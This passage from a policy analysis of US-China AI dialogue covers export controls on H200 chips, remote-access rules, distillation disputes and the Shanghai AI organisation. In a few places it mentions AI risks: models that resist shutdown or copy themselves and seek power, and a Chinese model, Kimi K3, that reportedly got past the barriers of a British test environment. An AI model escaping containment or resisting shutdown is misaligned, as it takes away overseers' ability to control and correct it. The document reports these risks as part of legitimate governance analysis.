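The Party's habit of controlling society may make Chinese leaders receptive to the fear of losing control of AI. Gewirtz says that under Xi the Party plans for catastrophe more than any other government he can think of. But the habit of control is much older than the Party's interest in runaway AI, and the officials who dismissed the danger in Geneva served the same Party, so something else, such as more capable models, must have made the fear seem urgent.

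The same habit could instead direct attention towards speech and unrest. Sheehan calls Beijing's pattern of handling new technologies "control, harness, govern". Officials first restrict a technology's effects on political information, then spread the technology through the economy, and finally deal with its wider social effects. With AI, they regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots from 2021 to 2023. This account explains China's compulsory tests well and fits the specialists' ranking of misinformation and jobs above catastrophic risk. It does not explain why official frameworks also describe AI that copies itself and seeks power.

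Experts may have gotten those passages included by expressing their own concerns in the leaders' language of control. For example, a scientist might want companies to test whether their models resist being shut down. Asking officials to slow AI development would challenge their plans for economic growth, so she could instead ask them to keep AI "controllable", a word Xi has applied to the technology since 2017.

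The timing partly supports this account. Huang was writing about superhuman machines in 2015. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of AI as capable as a person, and Xue's committee called for human control two years before Xi did. Experts have also raised AI risks through unlikely organizations. In November 2025 Zeng helped lead a report on managing frontier model risks for the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organizes, according to AI Safety in China. But experts can only suggest a phrase, and officials decide whether to adopt it. The account therefore explains where the ideas came from better than why the leaders accepted them.

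Experts mean different things by control. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about the difficulty of controlling neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, and he thought deepfake fraud was already a serious danger. An official could agree with him without thinking that a machine might one day seek power.

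These accounts can all be partly true, since scientists, regulators and Party leaders may have different reasons for using the same words. The evidence is strongest for the scientists' concern and the regulators' attention to speech and unrest, and weakest for fear among Party leaders, because outsiders see little of what they say in private.

Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish between these explanations. If leaders fear losing control of AI, they are likely to raise specific dangers in closed Party meetings, pay for tests of how models behave on their own, and delay a valuable Chinese model that fails those tests. If they mainly fear unrest, they are likely to respond to an accident by restricting news of it and watching for protests, while leaving the company to investigate the technical cause. If the concern comes mostly from experts, official warnings are likely to fade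 when those experts lose access to the leadership, even if AI keeps improving.

American officials could look for some of this evidence in the dialogue by asking for details, as Sheehan advises. A Chinese official who can explain which rule or test is supposed to prevent which failure has probably thought more about the problem than one who can say only that humans must control machines.

A serious accident involving a Chinese model would be the best test of whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI. Singer and colleagues expected risks from Chinese laboratories to worry the leadership more than risks from foreign ones, because China blocks its citizens from using many foreign products. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British government test environment. In an article on AI threats the following month, Chen Yixin singled out American models, although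 leaders who feared AI itself should have been alarmed by Kimi K3 too.

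## What else does each government want from the talks?

Chen Yixin's warning about Mythos was as much about a rival as about a dangerous technology. Both governments have reasons to talk about AI besides safety and domestic politics. American officials may want to bargain while their companies are ahead, or to find out what Chinese laboratories can do. Chinese officials want access to better chips and recognition as an equal. Both governments also want to protect their trade truce.

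### Negotiating from the lead

In May Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three research assistants. He also told CNBC that he did not think the talks would happen if China led the race. Lawder reports that Bessent wanted to apply "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" to AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

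If the two countries agree on common testing methods, they are likely to adopt those of the country with the best models, which probably has the most experience testing them. That advantage shrinks as the other country catches up, so the leading country has a reason to settle standards early.

The American lead was already narrow by one measure. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that in March the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But such comparisons are a poor measure of hacking ability, and this one predates Mythos. Private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China.

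Bessent may have talked about America's lead in AI mainly to reassure Americans who see any talks with Beijing as a concession. If he had mainly wanted to establish American standards while the lead lasted, he would probably have brought a draft standard to New York in September. He brought a proposal for a warning line instead, and Trump rejected global rules the same week. By November Bessent was speaking of exchanging best practices, which is a more equal arrangement than rolling out American ones.

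### What Washington could learn

Talks can also be a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She argued in July that talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going", and asked whether Washington wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, let alone how to exploit them.

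Chu left that post long ago, and current officials give gentler reasons. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the key aim was "avoiding shared risks", according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). Still, a Chinese official who read Chu's remarks would have good reason to say little in the talks.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that the two governments could explain how they organize "red teams", the testers who try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data. That limit might suit both sides. Trade negotiators have done most of the known talking so far, and they would be able to tell an intelligence agency little about a Chinese model's weaknesses.

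### What China may buy and what it may rent

A company needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and the best ones come from the American firm Nvidia. Export controls keep the most powerful chips from Chinese buyers, but the Commerce Department can license sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip. Under rules from January 2026, the US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must first pass through the United States for testing.

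During the May summit, Reuters reported that the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in total. Nvidia had delivered none when the Fudan researchers wrote later that month. AsiaOne reports that in November Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders".

Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers put more blame on the American conditions. They write that China worries about someone tampering with the chips or installing a backdoor during the detour through the United States. Beijing might also see paying Washington a share as accepting American authority over its supply chains. Both explanations may be right. Chinese-made chips made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, so Beijing has an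 alternative if it dislikes the American terms, though Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. For example, a developer in Hangzhou could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. The Commerce Department restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

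According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million points on the US government's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across several linked data centres. Those already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

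The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will divert them. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes two exceptions to the rental limits, listed in the last two rows of this table.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | American rules in late November 2026 |
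|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's most advanced chips | Not permitted |
| Buy H200 chips | Permitted with a licence |
| Rent a large amount of computing power in Malaysia | The data centre needs American approval |
| Rent computing power in the United States | Still permitted |
| Rent computing power abroad for a system that recommends content | Still permitted |

### Why it matters that the Treasury leads

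Beijing has long wanted to discuss export controls, and its delegation raised them in Geneva in 2024. According to Stanciuc, Greer said in September 2026 that the talks excluded controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them.

The two subjects were separate on the agenda, but Bessent was handling both for the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, and in May Bessent had said that decisions about the H200 belonged to Commerce. But when BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it stated that the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent heads, had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent had also voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down after the rule came out.

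He Lifeng's counterpart in the AI talks can therefore influence policy on both chips and tariffs, regardless of what the agenda excludes. The Treasury helped tighten technology controls three days before a summit, although a finance ministry might be expected to relax them to get a trade deal.

The rule's timing may have had more to do with American politics than with China. The rule came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress would scrutinize how the administration handled chips reaching China, so the White House had reason to look strict.

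### Has either side traded safety for chips?

In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease export controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. For example, Beijing might agree not to release the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities in return for a chip better than the H200. Singer wants Washington to reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. If Beijing broke its promise, Washington could not take the chips back, and Chinese companies could use them to train more powerful models.

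There is no public evidence that the H200 approvals were given in exchange for the dialogue. They became known during the summit that produced the dialogue, which might suggest a link, but Bessent said he had no knowledge of the approvals, and Chinese companies hardly used them.

The events of November are better evidence, because Washington tightened the controls just before the leaders met. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised "necessary measures" and said the new rule went against what the two sides had agreed. PTI's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes him calling it "typical economic coercion". Yet Ng reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport that same week, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. If Bessent's account is right, Xi also agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions.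 A government trading its cooperation on AI for chips would have been more likely to withhold it that week.

Beijing may still have withheld some cooperation. The chip rule could be one reason there was no public sign of a separate AI session in November, though neither government has said so.

Beijing's stronger bargaining tool is its mineral exports. Stan describes an unwritten understanding behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing to the United States. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 November, so it could retaliate for the chip rule by letting the suspension lapse. American officials were already complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. The United States would lose much less if China stopped exchanging views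 about AI.

### Keeping the truce alive

AI talks might help the truce more indirectly, by giving the two leaders something to agree on. In September they extended the truce by two months beyond its original expiry date of 10 November. Their governments are negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China has agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans over two years. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that in his November speech, Bessent presented the AI dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment, and called the frequency of the leaders' meetings historic.

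The two governments avoided most of the difficulty of AI by agreeing only to talk about it. The consultant George Chen told Ng that farm trade was relatively straightforward compared with AI and chip controls, so AI would otherwise be an odd choice for governments that only want easy results.

The two governments have continued to air other disputes during the dialogue. Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, reports that Greer pressed He Lifeng on China's promises about farm purchases and rare earths during a video call in early November. According to Xinhua, the Chinese side complained about American trade restrictions on the same call. If the governments want good summits, that would help explain why they have announced progress on AI around the leaders' meetings, with little public activity in between.

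### Open-weight models and copying

In May Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Brookings notes that almost all Chinese models are open source, so Washington has reason to ask Beijing to hold back the most dangerous ones. It also has a commercial reason to ask, because Chinese models are cheap and have gained users among American companies, and the Fudan researchers expect Chinese software tools and cloud services to spread along with the models.

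Beijing would probably resist. Brookings expects it to see such pressure as a backdoor way to hold back its AI industry. Washington would also be asking China for something it does not require of American companies, and Trump's AI Action Plan praises the "geostrategic value" of open models. So far Bessent has proposed competing instead, saying in September that the United States needed to develop more open models to counter China's. The texts the two governments published in September do not mention open models, so if Beijing joined the talks to protect them, it has conceded nothing yet.

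American officials have complained more openly about the copying of American models through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. This can cost much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In a memorandum issued before the May summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Beijing accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News. Distillation could also make AI less safe if the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, but companies that lose customers to cheaper copies have a commercial reason to complain regardless of safety.

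Chinese institutions also want access to American models. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with trusted partners, had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and power companies could have used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. But Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and Brookings advises leaving it out of the talks.

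### Recognition and the new organization in Shanghai

The talks also give Beijing recognition. The Fudan researchers interpreted Bessent's remarks in May as the first public American acknowledgement that China could stand "on equal footing" as a competitor. That interpretation is generous, since Bessent had also called the Chinese "substantially behind us". The Associated Press reported that in September he was still calling the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

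Chinese state media also emphasize respect. Shi and Liu quoted Bessent's remark in his November speech that the two presidents had a friendship "built on mutual respect". They left out his warning, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. This is only modest evidence that the Chinese government wants recognition, because state media tend to present the relationship warmly just before a summit.

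Beijing has put more effort into winning support from developing countries. On 16 July, the day before Xi's speech on AI in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in the city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members and describes the organization's aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty.

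Beijing's creation of an international organization is fairly good evidence that it wants to lead on AI governance, since this takes more work than giving a speech. But Beijing didn't need Washington's permission to create the organization, so that goal doesn't explain why it is also talking to Washington. Other governments may take the organization more seriously if its host is also negotiating with the United States, and the organization gives Beijing another forum if those negotiations fail.

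The November chip rule may help Beijing win further support. Indonesia, one of the organization's founders, is now among the countries that need American licences for advanced chips. Pakistan, another founder, has raised worries at the UN Security Council about access to technology. China can offer such countries open-weight models to download and run themselves, although they will still need chips to run them.

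### Is safety talk a way to hold back a rival?

Some Americans suspect that Beijing wants safety talks to slow the United States down while Chinese companies catch up. Bessent hinted at a milder version of this suspicion in May when he said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The Chinese delegation's focus on export controls in Geneva also gave Americans some reason for it.

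In September, China's foreign ministry criticized an essay by Amodei that called for American companies to slow down, and Global Times, a state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. This reaction suggests that Beijing may not simply be trying to gain time for Chinese companies to catch up. But Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China, so a slowdown on his terms might have left Chinese companies just as far behind. Beijing might still welcome a slowdown on better terms, though nothing it has agreed with Washington so far would slow an American company.

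Chinese critics suspect the opposite, that Americans talk about safety in order to contain China. Amodei's support for chip restrictions made this easier to believe. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, replied that it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole safety debate as geopolitical competition. He pointed out that Chinese policy documents list finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as sectors that frontier AI could endanger. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also said that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI.

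The Brookings commentary, by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, proposes talks that would give both sides less reason for suspicion. Technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they test for and reduce a short list of dangers, such as help with building biological weapons. Each government would then adopt whatever it found useful, without asking for anything in return. The proposal is based on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce that statement, because each already wanted, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control. They would keep chips out of the talks, and they warn Washington not to use safety discussions to limit Chinese models.

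This approach can work only for measures that each government is willing to take alone. It would not produce an agreement to delay powerful models if each side feared that the other would use the time to get ahead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander consider that too ambitious for now. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* also set low expectations, because the two governments have different priorities, politics and business models.

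McGuire, like Brookings, would keep chips out of the talks. He argues that even tighter export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". The November rule was an early test of that view. Trump and Xi still met that week, and Bessent reported an understanding on military AI. But by early December the governments had not announced any of the regular technical exchanges Brookings recommended.
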